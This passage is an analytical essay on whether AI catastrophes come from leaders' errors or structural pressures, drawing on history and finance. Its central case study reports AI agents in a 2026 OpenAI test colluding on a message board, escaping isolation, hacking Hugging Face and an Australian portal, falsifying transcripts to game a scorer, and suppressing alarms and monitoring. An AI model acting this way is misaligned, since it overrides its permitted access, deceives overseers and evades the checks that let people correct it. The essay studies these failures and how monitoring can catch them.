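Delay is most dangerous when a problem grows by itself. Suppose a hostile program controls one computer, and the number it controls doubles every day. After three days it controls eight, which a small team could clean up by hand. After ten days it controls more than 1,000, and after twenty more than a million. A developer's slowness matters less when the people under attack are alert, because they may stop the program first.

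### Disasters ranked by embarrassment

In 2023, Alex Lawsen ranked several ways AI could kill most of humanity by how embarrassing it would be to let them happen. Lawsen put a terrorist attack planned with the help of an AI model near the top, because the big developers can foresee that danger and already work to prevent it. Lawsen ranked close to it a model that imitates an angry person and does something terrible, since people should already have seen smaller incidents of the same kind.

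In the scenario in the middle of the list, people hand more and more decisions to systems that seem helpful but that nobody understands. Lawsen compares this to the short-term thinking and failure to cooperate seen in climate change, but finds it a little less embarrassing because experts might reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. A model that hides its aims until it has enough power is less embarrassing still. The least embarrassing disaster is a sudden leap in AI ability that defeats safety methods that had been working almost perfectly.

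The ranking measures how far people would have fallen short of what they could reasonably have done, not how likely each disaster is. When a reader asked for probabilities, Lawsen replied that they were still a long way off. The disasters at the top would require serious errors, while those at the bottom come close to no-fault catastrophes. Lawsen admits that embarrassment is subjective. A developer should be ashamed of failing to notice a terrorist among its users, but could hardly foresee every accident that millions of curious people might cause.

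### Why the number of developers matters

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2022 that the danger depends partly on how many actors can deploy a dangerous system, because one grave mistake may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of making such a mistake, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one fails to is about 40 per cent. To bring that down to 5 per cent, each developer would have to cut its own chance to about 0.5 per cent.

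In the same calculation, if one of the ten companies could never make a grave mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would fall only from 40 to 37 per cent. No single developer could therefore remove most of the risk by being more careful, even though every resulting catastrophe would be somebody's error.

Developers that use the same methods will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. If they always erred together, the chance that any of them erred would be 5 per cent, so the true figure is probably between 5 and 40 per cent. Later safeguards could also keep a grave mistake from becoming a catastrophe. If they stopped nine out of ten such mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 5 per cent.

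### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task by itself. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the intrusion.

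OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks they could not complete honestly.

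OpenAI's technical report gives the dates on which its staff could have intervened.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alarm leads responders to agents probing the internal network, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
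| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests of hacking ability |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with the intrusion |

Restarting the tests on 7 July is the clearest error. Responders had known for two days that agents had taken over an internal service. They closed the routes they knew about but had not established whether the agents could find another, and the agents regained internet access the next day. The downside of waiting longer would have been a delay to some of OpenAI's test results.

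The advice on 27 June is a little easier to understand, because people who run a hacking test expect to see hacking. But the responders had traced the activity to agents using the service as a message board and a way into the network. A careful person would have stopped the test until somebody could explain why agents that should have been isolated were working together.

It is less clear what senior people knew. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered, although other staff had come across it in May and June. As at NASA before the Challenger launch, the warning had not reached the people with the authority to act on it. This partly excuses their decision to restart the tests, but not running such tests without making sure that staff would pass on such warnings.

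OpenAI also failed to use a precaution it already had. It ran automatic monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on most of its internal coding work but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident and knew what to look for. But some agents had written plainly that they were probably doing something unauthorised, so even a crude monitor might have detected it.

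The test encouraged cheating. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. An agent that could not solve its task therefore had nothing to lose by trying to cheat. OpenAI could have removed the doubtful tasks or rewarded agents for stopping, although it might not have guessed how far the agents would go.

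Some of OpenAI's conduct was defensible. It had tested the isolated environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown weaknesses in another company's software, which a careful person could not have named in advance. By 5 July, however, OpenAI knew that its agents could find such weaknesses, and it should have expected them to find more.

Careful people in these jobs would probably have prevented the intrusion. They could have stopped the test on 27 June, kept it off after 5 July or switched on the monitors. Acting on the sighting in May might have achieved more, because OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using the message board. The warnings look clearer in hindsight, but the alarm in June and the takeover of the internal service were on record before the attack on Hugging Face.

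OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in an announcement published the same day that they "should have". In November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident a complete error, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He also defended OpenAI's practice of releasing systems gradually, arguing that some risks appear only once a product is used in the outside world. That argument doesn't explain the July incident, because OpenAI had intended to keep those agents away from the outside world, though it may be a good reason to release products early.

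### Error or misconduct?

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He also alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If OpenAI's leaders knew that the danger was unacceptable, developing the models without those safeguards was misconduct and not merely error.

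The published evidence supports error much better than misconduct. It shows that OpenAI had warnings, but not that the people who let the tests continue believed they were imposing an unacceptable risk. Internal messages could change this assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report leaves out the employees' reasoning, so readers cannot tell whether anybody argued for stopping. No court has ruled on the allegations.

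OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The tug owners who had no radios could have made a similar argument, and the court still held them liable.

METR's review cannot settle who was at fault, because it covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from what they published. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting, but they stood by their conclusions. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Six days of outside access is far more than companies usually allow, but OpenAI's account of the most important decisions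 is still the only one available.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitors on all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. When a monitor raises one of the most serious alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The on-call staff in June seem to have needed a reason to stop the test, but this rule would have required them to justify continuing it. The company is also setting clearer rules about who must be told about a problem and who can approve a restart, which addresses the mistake of 7 July.

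OpenAI put its research models behind several separate barriers, so that a single failure should no longer let them out. It also paused part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Altman said a quarter of its product engineers had moved to security work.

A later incident gives some evidence of how well this works. In September, a model in training reached the internet because of a mistake in the network settings. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had taken more than a week to notice the July incident. The September incident is better evidence than a replay of the July one, because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. But the model still reached the internet,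 so the incident shows an improvement in detection more than in containment.

Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. According to the lawsuit, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alarms and turn off monitoring. In the July incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The changes were small and meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, but people reading those transcripts would also have seen a false record.

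This also affects Lawsen's ranking. In 2023, people who trusted a deceptive model could have pointed out that they had seen deception only in artificial experiments, but that excuse is much weaker after 2026.

### The late notice to Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal's data was not considered sensitive. OpenAI says it discovered this in August, while looking through past activity for misbehaviour. On 10 September it emailed a government agency's general address, and the message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

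Taking until August to find the breach may have been defensible, since OpenAI was searching an enormous number of records. But OpenAI erred by waiting until September to report it and then writing to a general address. Telephoning the cyber security centre would have taken little effort. OpenAI could not be sure it understood everything the agent had done, and the Australians could not check their own systems until they knew about the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that the company later admitted its initial responses "fell short".

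Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that revealed delays within the Australian government too. In a fast-moving emergency, if a developer warned a government late and the government was slow to read the warning, the delays would add up.

In November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Another concerned a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The offence would punish carelessness as well as deliberate wrongdoing, but not defensible conduct. The government did not publish the review's findings, which makes it harder for other companies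 to learn from them.

### How much the incidents reveal

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches that happened during evaluations that somebody had set up wrongly. People will always make such mistakes occasionally. They become a leader's error when a single wrong setting is enough to give a capable model access to other people's computers, because a leader can require a second barrier and an independent check before each test begins.

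METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to keep systematic records and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Such records would help identify recurring errors.

The existing counts are hard to interpret. Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents" at OpenAI, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are times the company reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks. Companies can report only what they discover, so a company that looks harder will seem to have more accidents. Calculating how often things go wrong would also require knowing how many tests ran without trouble.

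The incidents show that leading developers make every kind of error in Karnofsky's story except, as far as anyone has disclosed, losing a model to thieves. They also show that a mistake can last for weeks, since more than six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the attack on Hugging Face.

We cannot estimate from these incidents how often such errors would end in catastrophe, just as we cannot work out how small the risk of accidental nuclear war is from the years without one. The danger may also rise as models become more capable, so even a long record of harmless incidents would be a poor guide to the next one.

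The July tests make agents look more dangerous than they would be in ordinary products. OpenAI had removed safeguards and given its agents an unusually long time to work on tasks that some could not complete. In later experiments, it found that the usual safeguards could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems they weren't allowed to access.

But the damage was also limited for reasons that might not apply next time. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their activity declined as their runs ended. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests, as KQED reported. A model trying to stay in control would have had more reason to hide, and another victim might not have noticed it.

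The incidents also change what counts as an error. In the spring of 2026, a developer could have argued that nobody had seen agents organise an attack together. A company that now runs similar tests without monitors can no longer argue this, because OpenAI published its account in August.

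## Whether the two kinds can be separated

In most of the real disasters described so far, people made bad decisions under pressure. Uber's engineers switched off a brake because they feared for their unit, and Aloha's mechanics worked overnight on aircraft that had to fly the next day. A critic could argue that disasters normally happen this way, so sorting them into leaders' errors and no-fault catastrophes makes little sense.

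The critic points out that people who are short of time and money make more mistakes. Competition also favours leaders who take risks, because their gambles often pay off for years and they get ahead in the meantime. A race therefore produces careless decisions and puts people in charge who are inclined to make them. An inquiry into almost any disaster would then find both errors and the pressure behind them, and could not tell which was the cause.

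### Pressure and the people it promotes

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) describes how pressure leads to accidents. He pictures work as moving within three limits: the point where the organisation goes bankrupt, the most work staff will accept, and the point where the work becomes unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both habits move the work towards the safety limit. People also vary what they do from day to day, so eventually somebody crosses it.

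People seldom notice safeguards gradually weakening, because when one department lets its safeguard lapse, the other departments' safeguards usually still work. Whether a shortcut is safe depends on which shortcuts other departments are taking, and nobody sees them all.

In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions by people in separate parts of the business, each trying to save time or money in their own job. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Managers moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock it differently, and pressed for punctual departures.

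Rasmussen concludes that if somebody had prevented the mistake that set off an accident like this, another mistake would very likely have set one off later. This affects the replacement test, which is used to judge whether a catastrophe would still have happened with careful people in the leaders' posts. A careful sailor at the bow doors would have prevented the disaster on that voyage, but perhaps not on a later one. The test therefore has to cover a period of years as well as the day of the disaster.

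Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from disasters, including the chemical leak at Bhopal and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. Companies that faced the same pressure and stayed safe would not appear in it, so it shows how drift happens but not how often. He also thought people could resist drift. Safety campaigns help if they are continuous, but he had more hope for making the limits visible, so that people know when they are close to them. A leader who knows about the drift and does neither is making an error.

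Competition could increase risk-takers' share of an industry even if no company becomes more reckless. Suppose an industry has 100 companies of equal size, 10 of them reckless. The reckless ones grow by 30 per cent a year and the careful ones by 10 per cent, but each reckless company has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing every year. After twenty years, about two thirds of the reckless companies will have collapsed, but the survivors will on average make up more than half the industry.

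Banking offers some evidence of this. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to explain the crash of 2008, found that pay encouraged big bets at every level, from the boardroom to the mortgage broker. But it also found that many firms and individuals took no part in the excesses. If some people under the same pressure declined to take the risk, the pressure didn't force the others to take it.

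Sam Clarke, who wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone, later came close to the critic's view. Clarke had used the Uber crash as an example of a structural cause. A reader objected that the engineers must have realised the car would be less safe, and had perhaps told themselves they had no choice. Clarke agreed, and wrote that things can go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of them. One could still label each disaster by its main cause, but Clarke thought it was unclear what "main" would mean and saw little need for the label.

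Clarke and the critic are right about the mixture, but that doesn't mean the causes cannot be studied separately. Suppose a lorry driver falls asleep after a fourteen-hour shift and crashes. We can ask separately what would have happened if he had pulled over when he felt tired and if his employer had limited shifts to eight hours. Either might have prevented the crash. The long shift helps explain why he kept driving, but he was still wrong to do it.

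### July 1914

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb in Sarajevo killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A week later, Germany's leaders promised to back Austria-Hungary in whatever it did about Serbia. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia mobilised its army to support Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and then France. Britain had joined the war by 4 August.

Historians have repeatedly changed their minds about who was to blame for the First World War. By the 1930s, most blamed impersonal forces. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer attacked that consensus. According to *Die Fischer-Kontroverse* (Schmidt and Graiff, 2011), he was the first German historian to examine a considerable number of the relevant documents, and he concluded that Germany's aggressive policy in the summer of 1914 had caused the war and that the countries had not slid into it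 by accident.

If Fischer was right, the replacement test has a fairly clear result. Careful leaders in Berlin would have refused to promise unlimited support, and Austria-Hungary would probably not have risked a war with Russia alone, so replacing one government would have been enough to prevent the war. If Germany's leaders also knowingly risked a European war for the sake of expansion, that was misconduct and not just error.

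Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility much more widely. According to HistoryNet, Clark finds a smoking gun in the hands of every major character and calls the outbreak of war "a tragedy, not a crime". In a review also called *The Sleepwalkers*, Scheinpflug notes that Clark concedes German and Austrian belligerence but says the Germans were not the only imperialists.

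Clark's conclusion is closer to a verdict of widespread error than to one of no fault. He describes decisions "saturated with agency" by people who were watchful but could not see the horror ahead. That clears them of planning the war, much as Diane Vaughan cleared NASA's managers of deliberately breaking the rules, but it doesn't show that a careful person would also have failed to see it coming. If the war needed a reckless decision in each of several capitals, careful people in any one of them might have prevented it. Russia, for example, could have delayed its general mobilisation while diplomats looked for a settlement.

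The American political scientist Jack Levy examined a question almost the same as the one used in the replacement test, which was whether the leaders' interests and constraints explained the war better than their mismanagement of the crisis. He concluded that war was already probable when the assassin fired, because of the alliances, the distribution of power, the leaders' interests and each country's domestic troubles. The leaders had only a little room for manoeuvre, and it shrank as the weeks passed.

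Levy's analysis is the best evidence that better crisis management would not have been enough. However, he counts the leaders' interests among the things that made war likely, and some of those interests would change under the replacement test. A careful person in Vienna would have had the same army and allies, but might have preferred a diplomatic humiliation to a European war. The same issue arose in the two-team model of an AI race, where leaders who minded losing less could have run the race safely. Levy shows that leaders who wanted what these leaders wanted had few ways out, which leaves open whether they should have wanted it.

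It also matters where the replacements come from. Price's review of Clark, *Causes of First World War explored by Cambridge historian*, describes the crisis as "the fruit of shared political culture". Van Evera calls one especially damaging belief the cult of the offensive. Soldiers and civilians across Europe assumed that attacking gave an advantage in war and that offensive solutions to security problems worked best. A country that believes this has a strong reason to strike before its enemy does. If the replacements had gone to the same schools and staff colleges, they might have believed it too.

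A belief that everyone shares can still be careless, as the tug owners' custom of sailing without radios was. The Polish financier Jan Bloch predicted in 1898 that modern rifles would force armies into trenches and a long stalemate. But in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japanese infantry took fortified positions despite terrible casualties, and many officers concluded that determined attackers would win. A careful general could have found the evidence ambiguous, but it is hard to see how he could have thought it strong enough to risk his country on a quick victory.

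If careful people had been in charge in every capital on 28 June 1914, they would probably have avoided a general war that summer. It is much less certain that they could have avoided one for the next ten years, because the alliances and war plans would still have been there in the next crisis. Good historians still disagree even though the archives have been open for generations, so an inquiry into an AI catastrophe should expect at most a rough probability from this test.

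### Can two peaceful states end up at war?

The argument over 1914 bears on a broader dispute about whether states that want only to be safe can end up fighting one another. If they can, a war or an arms race could occur without any leader being at fault. Otherwise, every war must result from aggression or a mistake.

Robert Jervis set out the pessimistic view in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm as well. Suppose each of two peaceful states loses 2 units of welfare by arming and would lose 10 if attacked while unarmed. Each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is an aggressor. Staying unarmed therefore has an expected loss of 3, more than the 2 lost by arming, so both arm, and each then takes the other's weapons as a sign of bad intentions. Jervis thought the problem was worst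 when attack was easier than defence and when nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when they could divide what they dispute and avoid the costs of war. One of his answers is that they may not be able to trust each other's promises. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. A would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first, but with probability 0.4 if B did. A can expect 0.6 from striking first, so it will not accept less. B can expect 0.5 from striking first, so it will not let A have more than 0.5. No division satisfies both, even though any division would leave them with more in total than a war would. In Fearon's model, this happens whenever the advantage of striking first, here 0.3, is greater than the two sides' combined costs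 of war, here 0.2.

Although nobody in this example miscalculates, a leader who attacked only to get the territory would be hard to defend, because a careful person would also count the other side's losses. It would be easier to defend a leader who struck because she had good evidence that an attack was coming.

Randall Schweller objected in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that a world made up entirely of peaceful states would have nothing to fear. The dilemma arises only if some state might be a predator, and in his view real predators have caused most of the trouble. Andrew Kydd added in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that peaceful states can prove they are peaceful by taking steps that would be too damaging for an aggressor. In the example of the two states that arm, one could withdraw its troops from the border or let inspectors in. If this lowered the other's estimate of the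 chance of aggression to 15 per cent, staying unarmed would have an expected loss of 1.5, and both could stop arming.

The two sides disagree less about the logic than about how often a convincing signal is available. Kydd argues that a careful leader would send such a signal if one were available, which makes many apparent tragedies errors. Without one, two careful governments can frighten each other into a race. AI currently looks more like this second case, the one Jervis worried about, because the same data centre can train a model that designs medicines or one that attacks computer networks, and an inspector looking at the building could not tell which it was doing. Better methods of inspection would make a treaty enforceable, and would also stop leaders from excusing a race by saying they had no convincing way to signal their intentions.

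### The financial crisis of 2008

American house prices began falling in 2006, and securities based on mortgages lost much of their value. Banks had borrowed heavily to buy these securities. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, lenders stopped trusting one another, and a deep recession followed in many countries.

The commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis split on what had caused it. Its six-member majority concluded that leaders in finance and government could have avoided the crisis but had ignored warnings. The Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgages but didn't. Executives at the lender Countrywide recognised that some of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences" but kept making them. Other leaders didn't know what their companies were doing. Senior managers at the insurer AIG, for example, didn't know the terms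 of its enormous bets on mortgages.

By the definitions used here, Countrywide's executives appear to have committed misconduct, while AIG's appear to have made errors. The majority blamed both kinds of people, but it also wrote that a crisis of this size could not be "the work of a few bad actors".

Three other members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, dissented in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They pointed out that Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and that large banks failed across Europe, in many cases under stricter rules than America's. They traced the bubbles mainly to cheap money from countries such as China, which had saved more than they spent. American regulation could not be the main explanation, they argued, if the same thing happened under different leaders and rules.

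This is about as close as history comes to the replacement test, but it replaces leaders with others who were not necessarily careful. Regulators in London and Dublin might have made the same errors as those in Washington. The dissenters' own lists include Australia among the countries with housing bubbles but not among those where large financial institutions failed. That suggests a bubble didn't have to destroy the banks, though Australia was also lucky to be selling minerals to a booming China.

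Thomas (2011), in *Statement of Bill Thomas*, told Congress that the dissent's ten causes were together enough to produce the crisis, and that removing any one of them would have prevented it. He doubted that any individual firm or its leaders had been essential. But two of the ten causes are that managers at many firms concentrated their bets on housing and held too little capital to cover their losses. So on his account, the crisis would have been prevented if the managers at all those firms had been careful, but not if only one firm's managers had been.

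The tenth member, Peter Wallison, wrote a separate dissent. He identified government housing policy as the cause without which history would have been different, and held it responsible for 27 million risky loans. The majority had examined the same policies and thought they contributed only marginally. The six members in the majority were Democratic appointees and the four dissenters were Republican appointees, which is a reason to distrust everyone's estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Still, PBS's *Financial crisis commission strikes some common ground* notes that the majority and the other three dissenters all blamed lower lending standards and the agencies that had rated bad securities as safe.

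### Prudent people and a crash

A crash can also come from people who are each being careful. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, compare financial markets to London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and began to sway violently within moments. When a gust of wind moved the bridge, a thousand strangers shifted their weight at the same time to keep their balance. This pushed the bridge further, so they shifted their weight again. Later tests found that the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, and then much faster when ten more joined them.

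Banks can do the same to a market by each following a sensible rule. Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of securities, has borrowed $95 billion to buy them, and must keep its capital at 5 per cent of what it owns. If prices fall by 1 per cent, its securities are worth $99 billion and its capital falls to $4 billion. To get back to 5 per cent, it has to sell $19 billion of securities and use the money to pay off debt, which leaves it with $80 billion. One bank can do this without much effect on the market, but if every bank does it at once, prices fall again and they all have to sell more.

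Danielsson and Shin found this pattern in the stock market crash of October 1987. Many investors protected themselves by selling shares automatically when prices fell. Formal programmes of this kind covered only about 3 per cent of the market's value. In the three days up to Friday 16 October, prices fell by about 10 per cent, and the programmes required $12 billion of sales. Investors sold only about $4 billion, so much of the selling was still to be done when the market opened on Monday, and share prices fell by more than a fifth that day.

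Danielsson and Shin call the engineers' oversight a blunder, although the pedestrians did nothing wrong. Someone who can see the whole system can often do what the people inside it cannot. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, British authorities suspended a solvency test for life insurers because enforcing it would have forced all the insurers to sell shares into a falling market. Government leaders could therefore err by leaving such a rule in place, even if every investor who followed it was behaving well.

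Danielsson and Shin wrote before 2008, so their cases cannot show how much of that crisis came from prudent selling. Such selling probably made the panic worse. But it doesn't explain why banks had so little capital when prices began to fall, and a careful bank would have held more.

Charles Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, rejected others' use of his theory of normal accidents to explain the 2008 financial crisis. He accepted that finance was complex and tightly coupled, but argued that this only made deception easier and spread the damage. He attributed the crisis to powerful people who knew the risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and society, and who had changed the rules to suit themselves.

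Palmer and Maher's *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010), in the same volume, defended the explanation Perrow rejected. They argued that unusually high mortgage defaults set off interactions that neither bankers nor officials were equipped to control. They also said wrongdoing played a part, and they proposed making the financial system simpler and less tightly connected.

Perrow is convincing about executives who sold securities they knew to be bad, but less so about the rest. The commission found that some senior people did not understand their own firms' positions, so they could not have been fully aware of the risks. Their failure to look was still an error. Careful people in charge of all the large banks and their regulators would probably have prevented a crash of that size, though some countries would still have had a slump in house prices. Palmer and Maher's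 remedy would also have helped, because a bank that owes less to other banks does less damage when it fails, whether its managers were incompetent or dishonest.

### Where the replacement test fails

One careful government might have been enough to prevent war in 1914, but one careful bank chief executive would have changed almost nothing in the 2008 financial crisis. The replacement test avoids this difference by replacing all the leaders at once, so it doesn't show how many of them would have had to behave differently.

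In the earlier example of ten AI companies that all skip the same safety test, each chief executive can truthfully say that her decision made no difference, although their errors together caused the disaster. Hiring a better executive at one company would help little. All ten companies would have to change, and a law or an agreement is more likely to achieve that.

Sometimes the right decision depends on how the other leaders behave. Suppose one company's system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, its rival's has a 6 per cent chance, and whichever company releases first will take the whole market. The safer company is a month ahead. Two more months of testing would cut its risk to 1 per cent, but the rival would release in the meantime. A careful executive who knew this would skip the tests and accept the 2 per cent. If a careful executive ran the rival as well, the two could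 agree to wait and bring the risk down to 1 per cent. So we cannot work out separately what each careful leader would do and then add up the results.

Even when everyone is careful, more than one outcome may be possible. In the example of the two peaceful states, both would arm if each put the chance of aggression at 30 per cent, and neither would if each put it at 15 per cent. Careful people could hold either estimate, so the test gives two answers. Which one applies may depend on an accident, such as whether two leaders got on when they met.

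The result also depends on how far back the replacement begins. A careful chief executive who took over a bank in 2003 could have kept it out of risky mortgages altogether, but one who took over in the week Lehman failed could have done very little. Starting earlier almost always makes a disaster look more avoidable, but it also makes the alternative history harder to estimate. For an AI catastrophe, running the test from several dates would be sensible. If careful leaders could have prevented it only by acting five years earlier, later leaders may have inherited a situation in which all their options were defensible but unsafe.

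Finally, the test involves imagining careful people in the leaders' posts, but it leaves out whether they could have kept those posts. A bank chief who gave up mortgage trading in 2005 would have reported lower profits than her rivals for two years, and her shareholders might have replaced her before events proved her right. The critic's point about promotion matters most here. Appointing better leaders may achieve nothing unless those who appoint them also stop rewarding recklessness, though this doesn't excuse the people who held the posts.

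### What survives of the distinction

The two kinds of catastrophe are best seen as the ends of a scale. At one end, a leader dismisses a clear warning that anyone careful would have acted on, and disaster follows. At the other, disaster comes from a fault nobody could have suspected, after everyone had taken sensible precautions. Most real cases fall in between, and their position depends on how much careful leaders would have lowered the probability of disaster. The probability that remains when every leader behaves defensibly is the residual risk.

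Invented figures show why nobody should expect to divide the total neatly between error and structure. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on whether there is a race and on whether the leaders are careful:

| | Careful leaders | Careless leaders |
|---|---|---|
| No race | 1% | 5% |
| Race | 4% | 20% |

A world with a race and careless leaders has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Careful leaders would lower it by 16 percentage points, and ending the race would lower it by 15. These reductions add up to 31 points, more than the whole risk, because many of the catastrophes need both a race and a careless leader, and either remedy would prevent those. So the question of what share of the danger comes from leaders' errors has no correct answer, but we can still sensibly ask how much danger careful leaders would remove while the race continues.

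In this example, the residual risk is 4 per cent with a race and 1 per cent without one. Which figure applies depends on whose conduct we are judging. The head of one company usually cannot end the race, but governments may be able to, so part of what looks like residual risk to a company can result from a government's error.

The distinction is therefore more useful for choosing remedies than for assigning blame. An inquiry can find that a chief executive made an error and still recommend a law, if the next chief executive would face the same temptation. It can also find that everyone behaved defensibly and recommend only a better test or a slower system. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the race contributed to its decision to restart its tests in July 2026. Clearer rules about who may approve a restart would have helped whether or not the race contributed, but a slower race would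 have helped only if haste was part of the reason.

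## Which kind is more dangerous

The more of the risk careful leaders could remove, the more of it comes from leaders' errors rather than from dangers that would remain despite defensible conduct. But "more dangerous" can mean more likely, more harmful, preceded by less warning, or harder to put right, and the two kinds of catastrophe don't rank in the same order on all four.

### Harm, warning and correction

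The two disasters in the opening example did the same damage because the AI system and its access to the grids were the same in both. The severity of a catastrophe depends mainly on what the system can do and how much people have connected to it, whoever was at fault.

Careful developers would probably have fewer disasters, but theirs could be worse. A careless company misses ordinary faults, which tend to show up early, while its system is weak and controls little. A fault that gets past every check a careful company can think of is more likely to stay hidden until the system is powerful. Customers also rely more on companies they trust. Suppose a company with a poor safety record sells its system to power grids serving 10 million people, and a company with an excellent record sells its system to grids serving 100 million. If the first system has a 5 per cent chance of failing and cutting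 off everyone it serves, and the second has a 1 per cent chance, the first would cut off 500,000 people on average and the second 1 million.

Errors can also add to the harm, because leaders who ignored warnings before a disaster may respond slowly once it begins. Nobody has measured either effect, so there is no good reason to expect one kind to be more severe than the other.

When leaders' error causes a catastrophe, somebody could almost always have learned of the danger beforehand by reading a report or running a test, because a decision counts as an error only if a careful person would have known better. Nobody can get that kind of warning about a fault that no existing test can detect. The dangers of a race between AI companies are easy to see in advance, but no company can do much about the race alone.

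Some harms grow slowly and still give little warning. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. One expert wrote that overreliance on AI "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", making it extremely hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. Another compared autonomous AI agents to an invasive species that is released in the hope of good results and is almost impossible to remove. By contrast, an expert on cyberattacks expected large attacks that people could not fully prevent but could probably recover from if they prepared.

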